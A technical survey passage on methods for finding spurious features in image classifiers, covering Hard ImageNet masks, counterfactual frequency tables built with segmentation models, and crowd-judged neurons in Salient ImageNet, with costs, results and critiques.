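RIVAL10's objects are mostly large and central. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) looked for small, off-centre objects instead and chose 15 ImageNet classes, including dog sled, snorkel, sunglasses and hockey puck. An earlier project had derived soft masks for most of ImageNet from neurons that respond to core features. In these 15 classes, every inspected neuron responded to a spurious feature, so people had to draw the masks.

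Crowd workers outlined the objects in 19,097 training pictures and 750 validation pictures. Five people outlined each validation picture, and a majority vote decided each pixel's label. The workers earned $0.20 per mask, or an estimated $12 to $16 an hour. This implies 45 to 60 seconds per mask and about four to five minutes of work per validation picture.

The main test removes the object and asks whether the classifier still gives its label. This table shows how often it did, for a ResNet-50 and for DeiT, a vision transformer of similar size, both with a last layer retrained on the 15 classes:

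| Validation pictures | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Object grey, in its own shape | 75.9% | 84.2% |
| Grey rectangle over the object | 69.4% | 80.5% |
| Rectangle filled with nearby background | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Random guessing would give 6.7%. DeiT also gave the original label more than half the time when it could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so having few labels to choose from doesn't fully explain the result. It may explain part of it, because a swimmer without a snorkel still resembles "snorkel" more than "hockey puck". RFS was also negative, at −0.18 for the ResNet-50 and −0.19 for DeiT at a moderate noise level.

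The negative RFS may come partly from the objects' size, since equal noise per pixel puts little total noise on a small object such as a hockey puck. When the researchers equalised the total noise instead, the two retrained models had about the same RFS on Hard ImageNet as on RIVAL10 at low noise levels, but not at higher ones. The object's position also matters, because classifiers usually receive only the central square of a picture, and this crop sometimes removes the object completely and leaves only background. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that spurious background features in ImageNet tend to be stronger when the object is small or off-centre.

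### Black patches and telltale outlines

A classifier may react to a blacked-out region, as it may to SPIRE's grey rectangles, because its training pictures contained nothing like it. Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet retrained on pictures with half the patches missing was much steadier, but auditing the retrained network means auditing a different model. In Hard ImageNet, filling the rectangle with nearby background instead of grey gave almost the same results, so the grey itself seems to matter little.

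A cut-out also reveals the object's shape. A grey patch shaped like sunglasses still suggests sunglasses, and a classifier that recognises the outline will appear to rely on the background. ImageNet-9 gives a rough measure of this. The ResNet-50 trained on random backgrounds, which gave no clue to the label, still labelled 26.7% of pictures correctly when the object was a black silhouette. When a black rectangle covered the object, it labelled 15.3% correctly, not far above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Newer models can also use outlines. In one setting of *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a vision-language model scored 47.9% on silhouettes against a white background, compared with 77.5% on the original pictures.

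In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) isolated the effect of a mask's shape by comparing a ResNet-50's accuracy under two masks of equal area. One was shaped like the object. The other was the same mask cut into four pieces, each moved to the opposite corner, so that it no longer had a meaningful outline. They found that grey or black masks left accuracy misleadingly high for sunglasses and obelisks, whose outlines are distinctive and whose real colours are close to the mask's. Masking can also make the background look less useful than it is. With the bird blacked out, the network often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse".

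Balasubramanian and Feizi's remedy, layer masking, carries the mask through the network along with the picture. At each layer, it fills the hole near its edge with averages of the neighbouring values to avoid a sharp border, and discards values that depend only on hidden pixels. With this method, a ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet when half of each picture was removed in small patches. Layer masking needs access to the network's layers. Training on pictures with grey patches is simpler and makes a model less sensitive to grey, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found that such a model could still use the mask's outline.

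The way a background changes can alter which model appears to rely on it most. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) tested 72 models on pairs of ImageNet-9 pictures with the same object and different backgrounds. It gradually sharpened both pictures from a blur, either across the whole image at once or patch by patch, and recorded how far the model's scores for the two differed along the way. Both procedures ended with the same pictures, but the average difference during sharpening was almost 80% larger with patches, and the two rankings of the models had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.26. Measures based on partly degraded pictures, including RFS, may therefore be less stable than the BG-Gap, which compares finished ones.

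### How much, but not which thing

An object mask can show that a classifier uses the background to recognise ships, but not whether it relies on the water, the coast or the sky, because the mask treats them all as background. It also misses spurious features inside the object's outline, such as a watermark across a ship's hull, and properties of the whole picture, such as viewpoint. For example, photographers usually photograph howler monkeys from below, and Hard ImageNet suggests that classifiers may use this viewpoint.

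RIVAL10's attribute masks are more specific, but they cover parts and properties of the object. Greying out a single attribute, such as the wheels of a car, usually lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Masks can show that a classifier relies on the background, but a person still has to look at pictures to name the specific feature. In the RIVAL10 study, Moayeri and colleagues used the masks to sort the test pictures by how much brighter the saliency map was on the object than on the background, then inspected those at the bottom of the list. They identified water and coasts for ships, and branches and bird feeders for birds. Their evidence for each feature was a saliency map.

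If the backgrounds already have names, software can group the predictions by background instead. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) did this for CLIP and found that railway tracks strongly elicited the predictions "locomotive" and "bullet train", even in pictures of other things.

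## Segmentation by a pretrained model: counterfactual frequency tables

Masks drawn by hand take a lot of work to make, and a mask of the whole background doesn't show which part of it affects the classification. A pretrained segmentation model can help with both problems because it divides a picture into regions and names each one, such as "rock" or "river". *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (Hinns and Martens, 2024) uses such models to edit one named region at a time, then counts which kinds of region most often change the classifier's label when edited.

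### From single edits to a table

1. A segmentation model divides each picture into named segments. In three of the four experiments this is DETR, which learned from COCO pictures and knows 133 names. They cover surroundings such as rock, grass and river as well as objects. Pixels that DETR leaves unnamed become a segment called "unrecognised".
2. Software edits one segment and leaves the rest of the picture alone. It can blur the segment, shift its colour, or have a generative model fill it with something else.
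3. The classifier labels the edited copy. If the label has changed, the software records the segment's name, and optionally its position and the picture's true class.
4. After doing this for every segment in every picture, the software adds up the label changes by name.

Hinns and Martens call each recorded change a SCAP explanation (Semantic Counterfactuals for Accurate Picture). The total for a name $l$ is its counterfactual frequency:

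$$\text{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_x} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{label}(S_x^j) = l \ \text{ and } \ g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\right]$$

Here $S_x^j$ is segment $j$ of picture $i_x$, $c_x$ is the classifier's original label for the picture, and $g(i_x, S_x^j)$ is its label after that segment is edited. Across all $n$ pictures and the $m_x$ segments in each, the sum counts the segments named $l$ whose editing changed the label.

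The procedure needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on a model whose internals are hidden. Because it groups by name, it counts a watermark as the same thing in any corner. SpRAy does worse when position varies. When Hinns and Martens gave it digits at four positions, its clusters mostly matched the positions instead of the digits.

### Common segments and rare ones

A raw count favours whatever appears most often. Suppose a tester edits the segments of 1,000 pictures, none of which has two segments with the same name:

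| Segment | Pictures with it | Label changes | Share of all label changes | Share of all pictures | Share of edited segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 800 | 80 | 53% | 8% | 10% |
| Watermark | 50 | 50 | 33% | 5% | 100% |
| Person | 400 | 20 | 13% | 2% | 5% |

Grass has the highest count, but removing it rarely changes the label, whereas removing the watermark changes it every time. The watermark ranks first only in the last column, which gives SPIRE's prediction-change rate, computed with segments from a model instead of a person.

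The paper's tables use all three kinds of percentage under the same heading, "Frequency". For example, the results for climbing pictures are shares of all label changes, while those for horses and zebras appear once as a share of all pictures and once as a share of detected segments. Percentages from different tables can't be reliably compared without checking which kind each table uses.

### Results on four sets of pictures

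| Pictures | Classifier | Segmenter | Edit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one background colour per digit | Small network | A rule that finds the most common colour | Change to the next digit's colour | Background: 100% for every digit |
| People climbing | Small network | DETR | Blur | Rock: 46.2% of label changes |
| Rowing boats from ImageNet | ResNet-50 | DETR, water only | Fill with grass | Label changed for 68.8% of river segments and 71.5% of sea segments |
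| Horses and zebras from ImageNet | Two-class network | DETR, plus a second model for watermarks | Infill for watermarks, blur for the rest | Label changed for 24.5% of watermarks |

The digits are a sanity check. Each picture had only one segment, so the background would account for 100% of the label changes, however few there were. But the colour edit does show that the background's colour was what mattered, whereas a saliency map could only highlight the background.

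The climbing pictures come from Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a dataset of six actions whose training pictures show each action in a typical setting. The classifier was right on 99.43% of the training pictures but 21.41% of the test pictures, which show the actions in other settings. Some of that gap may come from memorising a small training set, but the table for climbing suggests that the setting contributes too. The next entries after rock were tree (11.7%), dirt (6.7%) and mountain (6.3%).

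The method looks less successful on the other five actions. For diving, usually underwater, the most frequent name was a general category for water, with two label changes in 520 training pictures. For throwing, usually on a playing field, the only name listed is "person", with 85 changes. For racing, usually on a road, the top three were car (49), motorcycle (24) and truck (18). With a test accuracy this low, the classifier can hardly have learned to recognise diving itself, so the diving table is probably near-empty because the edit was weak and blurred water still looks a lot like water.

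For the rowing boats, Hinns and Martens avoided this problem by having Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, replace the water with grass. The rates of around 70% suggest that a standard ImageNet model relies heavily on water. They are probably somewhat too high, because the generator sometimes damaged other parts of the picture. In one picture it altered the faces of the people in the boat and put text on the grass. A useful control would be to have the generator redraw the water as water, as LANCE's tests did with whole pictures, but the paper doesn't report one.

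### A watermark in a tenth of the horse pictures

The horse and zebra experiment is the most realistic test, because the spurious feature is rare. Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse pictures, or 5% of the whole set, and trained a classifier that reached about 95% accuracy. DETR's labels don't include watermarks, so they added Language Segment-Anything, which accepts labels from the user, and prompted it with "watermark" for every picture.

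The watermark ranked seventh by share of all pictures, at 1.2%, behind tree (5.3%), grass (4.6%), horse, person, sky and fence. It ranked first by share of detected segments, at 24.5%, narrowly ahead of banner (23.8%), rock (21.7%) and sand (21.2%). ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, so roughly 130 horse pictures had a watermark, and the margin of error on 24.5% is around seven points either way. The comparison is also uneven, because the watermarks were filled in and the other segments only blurred. The watermark's percentage doesn't make it stand out, but a person reading the table would still notice it because it obviously isn't part of a horse.

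Most of the pictures contained segments named "horse", which often included zebras, but blurring these segments changed the label in only 2.9% of all pictures. The classifier may have been able to classify the pictures without the animal, but more likely a blurred zebra still resembles a zebra. A classifier with two classes must also choose one of them when an edit has removed the evidence for both, so it may keep the original label by chance.

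Another table breaks down the label changes by the watermark's position, with 29.6% at the bottom left, 25.9% at the top left, and 22.2% in each of the right-hand corners. Hinns and Martens see a slight skew to the left and think it deserves further analysis. But the percentages match counts as small as 8, 7, 6 and 6, so the skew could easily be due to chance.

### What the tester has to decide in advance

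Any choice of segmenter and edit will miss some spurious features. DETR alone would have left the watermark out of the table, and blurring alone changes smooth regions such as snow and still water too little for their effect to show. Hinns and Martens therefore treat a CoF table as the result of a test that somebody must design for a particular purpose. They blurred segments to look for background features in general, but they chose the grass infill and the word "watermark" because they already suspected the water and the watermark. The 133 names cover many more backgrounds than SPIRE's 80 objects, so the method can find an unsuspected feature if its name is on the list and the edit changes it enough.

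Like SPIRE, CoF tables edit one thing at a time, so they can miss features that substitute for each other. SEDC, an earlier method from *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), handles this better. It adds segments to the edit until the label changes, each time choosing the one that lowers the class score most. CoF tables could use the same search, but they would then have to count combinations of names, and the classifier would have to label many more edited pictures.

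Many pictures produce no label change at all and so contribute nothing to the table, even if an edit greatly lowered the classifier's confidence.

### Segmenters that accept any name

Newer segmentation models have no fixed list of object categories. SAM 3, the latest of Meta's Segment Anything models, takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and marks everything in the picture that matches it. The user can also draw a box around an example, which helps when the object is rare or the model misses it at first (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). A tester could box one odd-looking tag and have the model find others in the same picture. A person still has to supply the phrase or the example.

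In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) used DINO-X, which also accepts any name, and had ChatGPT propose twelve regions for each class. They then removed any that were too abstract or hard to detect. DINO-X can choose segments by itself, but they supplied names to control the level of detail. To look for watermarks, they had to replace "neck" with "watermark" on the list. They write that this kind of prompting "requires expert oversight".

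This method, Segment Attribution Tables, uses a saliency map instead of editing the pictures. The software averages the map over each segment, ranks the segments in each picture, and combines the results by segment name. Hinns and Martens give three reasons for the change: counterfactuals leave some pictures unexplained, classifying many edited copies is slow, and simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with modern models.

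They trained a series of horse and zebra classifiers with watermarks on a growing share of the zebras. The watermark ranked clearly high once 15% of the zebras had one, while accuracy stayed similar on pictures with and without watermarks up to about 25%. This sensitivity is promising, but every test picture used for the ranking had a watermark, which an auditor can't normally arrange. Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency maps can highlight a tag that the model ignores, so a high rank is weaker evidence of reliance than a change in the predicted label.

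A language model can write the whole list of candidates. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 propose 32 candidates per class and used OWLv2, a detector that accepts any name, to find them in real pictures. They then asked chatbots that accept pictures whether an object of the class was present, and compared the answers on the pictures where OWLv2 was most and least confident that the candidate was there. Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. People who checked OWLv2's results agreed with 93% of them on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. This method needs neither a fixed list nor a person to write one, but what it can find is still limited, because GPT-4 also filtered out candidates that a detector would struggle with, such as sunlight.

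Open-vocabulary models can also replace the object masks of RIVAL10 and Hard ImageNet. *Concept Regions Matter* used Grounded SAM to separate objects from backgrounds, then checked which of the two CLIP had relied on when it made a mistake. To find the important regions, it stopped CLIP from using groups of similar patches, much as Jain and colleagues deleted patches, and measured how much CLIP's score fell. Only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet came from the background, while 46.6% were confusions between similar classes, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a kind of gibbon).

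### When the segmenter is fooled by context

A segmentation model is also a neural network and can have spurious features of its own. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested this with 2,146 edited pictures, each paired with a correct name and a misleading one. When they put a teddy bear in the snow and prompted SAM 3 with "polar bear", it marked the teddy bear with high confidence.

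| Segmenter | Misleading names accepted, all edits | Misleading names accepted, changed surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| SAM 3, with GPT-5.5 checking its masks | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 94.5% | 98.1% |

SAM 3 does much better than Grounded SAM 2, perhaps because it estimates separately whether the named thing is in the picture. Liang and colleagues designed these pictures to mislead, so error rates on ordinary photographs should be lower. But when an audit uses the same twelve names for every picture, some of the named things will often be absent. If the segmenter responds to "fence" by marking a zebra's legs, label changes caused by editing the legs will be counted under "fence" in the table. Hinns and Martens found that their open-vocabulary segmenter returned wrong segments more often than DETR did. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the masks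 before trusting the table.

### From drawing masks to designing the test

Hinns and Martens drew no masks. At COCO's rate of 79 seconds per outline, marking just one region in each of BAR's 1,941 training pictures would take about 43 hours, and marking every region several times as long. The results are also quick to read. For climbing, 21 names produced at least one label change, and only six accounted for 4% or more. One of the six was "unrecognised", so someone has to open the pictures to find out what it refers to.

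Most of the remaining work is designing the test, which involves choosing a segmenter and an edit, writing the names, and checking samples of the masks and edited pictures. Neither paper by Hinns and Martens reports how long this took. It could plausibly take a skilled person a day or more for a new dataset, and the work grows with the number of classes rather than the number of outlines. For Segment Attribution Tables, Hinns and Martens edited twelve names per class and picked 100 suitable pictures by hand for each of three ImageNet classes. Doing the same for all 1,000 classes would mean 12,000 names and 100,000 pictures.

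The segmenters also depend on earlier human work. DETR learned from COCO's hand-drawn outlines. For SAM 3, people checked the masks for the first 4.3 million pairs of pictures and phrases, and Carion and colleagues then trained AI models on those judgements to take over much of the checking. On new kinds of images, the AI checkers still needed some human supervision to judge whether the masks covered every instance, so a hospital may need people to repeat some of this work.

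## Crowd workers judging five images per neuron: Salient ImageNet

A segmentation model can only mark regions that belong to a predefined list of categories. Singla and Feizi instead find candidate features using the neurons of a trained network. During training, a network develops neurons that respond to whatever helps distinguish the classes, including spurious features. People then only need to look at five images per neuron and decide whether it responds to the object or to something else. Singla and Feizi applied this method to ImageNet to create a dataset called Salient ImageNet.

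### Two earlier attempts to use neurons

A ResNet-50 adds up contributions from 2,048 neurons for every class, which is far too many to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, retrained the last layer with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. An ImageNet classifier could then use only 20 to 30 neurons per class, and the version they studied had an accuracy of 72.2%, down from 74.0%.

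Wong and colleagues picked 1,000 pairs of classes that shared a neuron and showed crowd workers six pictures at a time, the three from each class that activated the neuron most. Five workers per task, at $0.07 each, said whether the pictures had a pattern in common, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern belonged to the object or its surroundings. The pictures came from two classes because pictures of a single class have many things in common, most of which have nothing to do with the neuron. The patterns included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When they edited these patterns into pictures of other classes, the classifier consistently changed its label to "ballplayer" or "snorkel".

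Singla and Feizi object that the workers saw no heatmap, although even images from two different classes can have several things in common. They also write that the method can analyse only adversarially trained models, not standard ones. This claim seems too strong, because the crowd study used a standard ResNet-50. A fairer complaint is that the method audits a network with a new last layer, and this network may rely on different features from the original.

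The other predecessor is Barlow, from *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020). It uses the neurons of a separate, adversarially trained network to describe the pictures, so the audited classifier can be of any kind. It then finds neurons whose activation helps predict whether the classifier is wrong, and builds a decision tree that isolates groups of pictures with many errors. Barlow can miss a spurious feature that causes no errors in the available pictures. For example, if a classifier uses water to recognise ducks and every duck in the dataset is swimming, Barlow has no mistakes to analyse.

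### Choosing five neurons out of 2,048

Singla and Feizi also take their neurons from an adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50, but they select them without looking at errors. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $k$ is its average contribution to the class score:

$$\text{IV}_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar{\phi}_j(k)$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight and $\bar{\phi}_j(k)$ is the neuron's mean activation over all training pictures that the network labels $k$. Suppose a tiny network had only five neurons, with these invented values for the class "drake", a male duck:

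| Neuron responds to | Mean activation | Weight for "drake" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Green head | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Curled tail feathers | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Sky | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Tree bark | 0.5 | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The importances add up to 1.52, the average score for "drake" excluding the constant. Water has the highest importance. The tail feathers have the largest weight but are seldom visible, and the sky activates its neuron strongly but adds little to the class score.

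Singla and Feizi keep the five neurons with the highest importance for each class. Because the formula uses an average, it favours features that are common within the class. The copyright tag was on about a fifth of the horse photographs, so a neuron for it would need activations five times as strong to rank equally with a neuron of the same weight that responds to every picture. The formula also never selects evidence against a class, such as the bark in the table, so it can't find negative patterns like the one SPIRE found between cats and ties.

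### The question for the workers

For each neuron, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five pictures that activated it most, among those the network had assigned to the class. Each picture appeared in three versions:

- the original;
- a heatmap of where the neuron was active. Before the last layers, each neuron has a coarse grid of values for the picture, and the software rescales this grid to lie between 0 and 1 and stretches it over the picture;
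- an amplified version, which the software makes by changing the pixels in 25 small steps, each chosen to raise the neuron's activation.

The method uses an adversarially trained network because of the amplified images. In an ordinary network, amplifying a neuron's response often changes the image in ways that look like noise, but here the changes tend to exaggerate something a person can recognise. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and the amplified image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

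Next to these pictures, the workers saw the name of the class, a definition, links to Wikipedia and three more photographs. They said whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, gave a reason, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers answered each question. If at least three chose "separate object" or "background", the neuron counted as spurious for that class. Otherwise it counted as core.

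Singla and Feizi arrived at the wording through some trial and error. They first described a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing what the object is, but workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. In the final version, workers judge only whether the feature is part of the object.

The amplified images may have mattered less than intended. In explaining their answers, workers used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified" 29 times. They were supposed to use the amplified images only when a heatmap was unclear, but a neuron whose heatmap covers both the object and something next to it could still have been mistaken for core.

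Each verdict applies to one neuron for one class. The neuron that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly", and one that apparently responds to mountains is core for "volcano" and spurious for "marmot".

### From five pictures to 65

Workers judged each neuron from five pictures. The software then extended that judgment to the 65 training pictures in the class that activated the neuron most, about 5% of the class, using their heatmaps as soft masks. The 1,160 neurons produced 75,400 masks, covering 52,521 different pictures because many pictures were in several sets.

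Applying a verdict on five images to a neuron's other images only works if the neuron still responds to the same thing in the 65th image as in the first. In a second study, workers compared the five images with the highest activations in each set with the five lowest, and said whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, a majority answered "same". This suggests that the verdicts carry over to images nobody has looked at, though the check doesn't cover the core features and can't show whether the original verdicts were right.

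### The price of a verdict

For 232 classes with five neurons each, the first study had 1,160 tasks and, with five workers per task, 5,800 answers. The second had 160 tasks and 800 answers. Singla and Feizi paid $0.10 per answer in the first study and report average earnings of about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per answer. The first study therefore cost about $580 and took 72 hours of work. (They also report 205 workers with an average of 5.66 tasks each, which would make only 1,160 answers. This is probably a slip, because the corresponding figures for the later, larger study do match five workers per task.)

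At the same rate, judging five neurons for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes 25,000 answers, or about 310 hours and $2,500, and yields 325,000 masks. Drawing that many by hand would take more than 4,000 hours at 45 seconds each, the fastest rate implied by the payments for Hard ImageNet, and somebody would first have to decide what to outline. Hand-drawn masks would be more precise, because a heatmap shows only roughly where the feature is and may not cover it completely.

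The workers needed no special training, only a record of at least 1,000 earlier tasks with 95% approved. It is easy to tell whether a highlighted patch belongs to a duck. Making a similar judgement about an X-ray would require a radiologist, but at 45 seconds per answer, each one would still cost little.

### What the workers found

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were judged spurious. These rates may not hold for ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose classes on which networks did especially well or badly.

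So far this describes the adversarially trained network. To find out whether an ordinary classifier relies on the same features, they add random noise where the mask $m$ is bright:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The noise $z$ is drawn separately for every pixel, $\odot$ multiplies it by the mask's value at that pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. A pixel with a mask value of 1 gets the full noise, and one with a value near 0 hardly changes. Unlike a black patch, noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ leaves the content recognisable, even if the mask is slightly inaccurate. The audit needs only the classifier's labels, not access to its internals.

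The clearest example is "drake". A standard ResNet-50 labels 95.4% of the drakes in the training set correctly. The core regions include the bird's head, and the spurious ones include water. Since some masks are larger than others, the same $\sigma$ puts more total noise on some regions, so Singla and Feizi repeated the test with stronger noise on the core regions:

| Region | Total noise | Accuracy lost | Total noise, stronger setting | Accuracy lost, stronger setting |
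|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core, neuron 1113 | 37 | 1.5 points | 60 | 16.9 points |
| Core, neuron 1339 | 33 | 4.6 points | 55 | 16.9 points |
| Core, neuron 736 | 29 | 0 points | 56 | 7.7 points |
| Spurious, neuron 925 | 47 | 41.5 points | – | – |
| Spurious, neuron 341 | 55 | 46.2 points | – | – |

Equal noise shrinks the difference a good deal, but this classifier evidently depends on more than the duck.

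In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This gap overstates the problem because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region. A single core mask also covers just one part of the animal, and the classifier can still use the others. Singla and Feizi show detailed results for 15 of the 34 classes and report similar trends at equal noise. Noise on the spurious region still did more damage in 11 of the 15. Noise on the core region did more in the other four, including house finches, where it lowered accuracy by 60.0 points, compared with 24.6 for the spurious region.

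Singla and Feizi also computed two averages over all classes. Core accuracy is the accuracy when noise is added to all the spurious regions, so that the classifier has to rely on the core ones, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy when noise is added to all the core regions. For four standard networks, both kinds of noise reduced accuracy by similar amounts at every noise strength. They conclude that the networks don't distinguish between core and spurious regions.

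That conclusion rests on an uneven comparison. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), a follow-up by two of the original researchers and a new co-author, points out that the two averages came from different images, because only classes with a spurious feature could contribute to core accuracy. The masks also overlapped. In one example, a spurious mask centred on the background also covered much of the object.

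### All 1,000 classes

The follow-up extended the labels to the remaining 768 classes with another 19,200 answers. In total, the workers judged 630 of 5,000 neurons to be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one such neuron. All five neurons were judged spurious in 15 classes, which make up Hard ImageNet.

Singla and colleagues also used the top 260 pictures per neuron instead of 65, which brought the number of masks above a million and gave the dataset its name, Salient ImageNet-1M. To check the masks, workers compared 15 heatmaps for every neuron, which took another 25,000 answers. The paper doesn't say what the workers were paid for these. The masks passed for 96.48% of the core features but only 86.83% of the spurious ones, so 83 of the 630 spurious features failed. A likely reason for the gap is that a duck's head looks much the same in every picture, while a neuron for water may also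 respond to wet sand or sky. The earlier 95% isn't directly comparable, since the new check reached four times as far down the ranking. It may also have been stricter, as the main text requires a majority of the five workers but the appendix requires at least four.

Because of these failures, Singla and colleagues stopped using the spurious masks to compare classifiers. They merged each picture's core masks, widened the result a little, and treated everything outside it as non-core. Core accuracy now meant accuracy with noise on this non-core area. They combined it with spurious accuracy in the same formula as the relative foreground sensitivity of RIVAL10 and called the result relative core sensitivity (RCS). The comparison covered 42 classifiers, all from 2022 or earlier, so it is mainly of historical interest. A selection, with accuracies in percent:

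| Classifier | No noise | Noise outside the core (core accuracy) | Noise on the core (spurious accuracy) | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 82.0 | 76.9 | 56.3 | 0.31 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 82.3 | 0.33 |
| DeiT-B (a vision transformer) | 95.8 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 0.22 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 73.1 | 65.4 | 55.8 | 0.12 |

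The average RCS was 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNets, and Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features. The table gives some reason to doubt this. Noise outside the core lowered accuracy by 1.1 points for DeiT-B and 7.8 for the ResNet-50. DeiT-B's RCS is low because noise on the object also barely lowered its accuracy, and with accuracies this high the score depends on a difference of three points. The comparison also used a single noise strength, while on RIVAL10 the transformers' scores rose as the noise increased. EfficientNet-B4 was even more accurate with noise outside the core than with no noise, so the noise must do something other than hide information.

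A separate analysis uses no noise and looks at the adversarially trained network's mistakes. For each of 324 classes, Singla and colleagues compared pictures that the network correctly assigned to the class with pictures that it wrongly assigned to it. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned pictures activated the spurious neurons more and the core neurons less, as expected if spurious features had caused the errors. The network labelled one fireboat an "airship", for example, apparently because of a cloudy sky. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious neurons helped to correct for misleading core ones. Spurious neurons can also help with single pictures, as when a flame reveals a matchstick that is mostly outside the frame.

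Researchers still use the dataset to test other methods. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) checks its measure against the masks by dividing the effect of disturbing the non-core area by the effect of disturbing the core. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) use the dataset to study regions that lower a class's score when added to the rest of the image. They find that Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for a prediction among regions, often give such regions more credit than a competing method does. One reason is that a region can raise the score when little else is visible but lower it in the full image.

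### Sorting real photographs by the same neurons

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, use the 5,000 verdicts without editing any pictures. They sort the pictures of a class by how strongly its spurious neurons respond:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

$S$ is the set of neurons that the workers judged spurious for the class, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$'s activation over the class. A picture scores 1 if its spurious neurons are on average one standard deviation more active than usual for the class. Ranking the "otter" pictures by score puts otters in water at the top and otters on land at the bottom. A classifier's spurious gap is the difference in its accuracy between the two ends of the ranking.

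All 89 classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on pictures with low spuriosity. The gap for each class was also highly correlated between classifiers, which suggests that the training data matters more than the type of network. Retraining the last layer on low-spuriosity pictures closed the gaps with little loss of accuracy, so the classifiers had apparently learned to recognise these objects but gave too much weight to something else. This makes it less likely that the gaps arose because the pictures were harder for other reasons.

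In some classes the gap was negative, so classifiers did worse when the spurious feature was present. Wang and colleagues attribute this to features that are more typical of another class. Many of the affected images were mislabelled or contained several objects, so the ranking can also help find labelling errors.

The original method requires adversarial training on every new dataset, which is difficult when there are few images. Wang and colleagues also showed a way to avoid this: they kept the network trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new last layer, which takes minutes. On UTKFace, a collection of portraits not designed to contain spurious features, they found such features anyway, with suits and ties for "male", the colour pink for "female" and glasses for "Indian". It is unclear how widely this approach works, because a network trained on everyday photographs may have no neuron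 for a chest drain.

### Features outside the top five

Five neurons per class is a small sample. Singla and Feizi found spurious features at every rank, and more at ranks four and five than at the top, so there are probably many among lower-ranked neurons. They recommend inspecting more than five for a thorough analysis. When Wong and colleagues let an adversarially trained ResNet-50 use only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.2% to 29.0%. Using only the other neurons, it reached 34.7%. They ranked neurons by weight alone, so the numbers don't transfer exactly, but a handful of neurons clearly can't account for most of what such a network does. The top five may also represent fewer than five distinct features, because several of them may respond to the same thing.

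The labour grows in proportion to the number of neurons inspected. Twenty neurons per class would take about 1,250 hours for all of ImageNet, still far less time than drawing the masks.

Another problem is that the ranking orders neurons by their importance to the adversarially trained model, whereas the person running the audit usually cares about a different model. Adding noise to the top-ranked neuron's region for "bullet train" lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.5 points, while doing the same to the fifth-ranked neuron's region for "sandbar" lowered it by 60. Any feature that the ordinary classifier uses but the adversarially trained one ignores won't appear on the list.

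The definition of "core" is strict, so a flame counts as spurious for "matchstick" even though it is decent evidence of a match. Not all 630 spurious features are therefore faults, and someone still has to decide which of them a classifier should do without.

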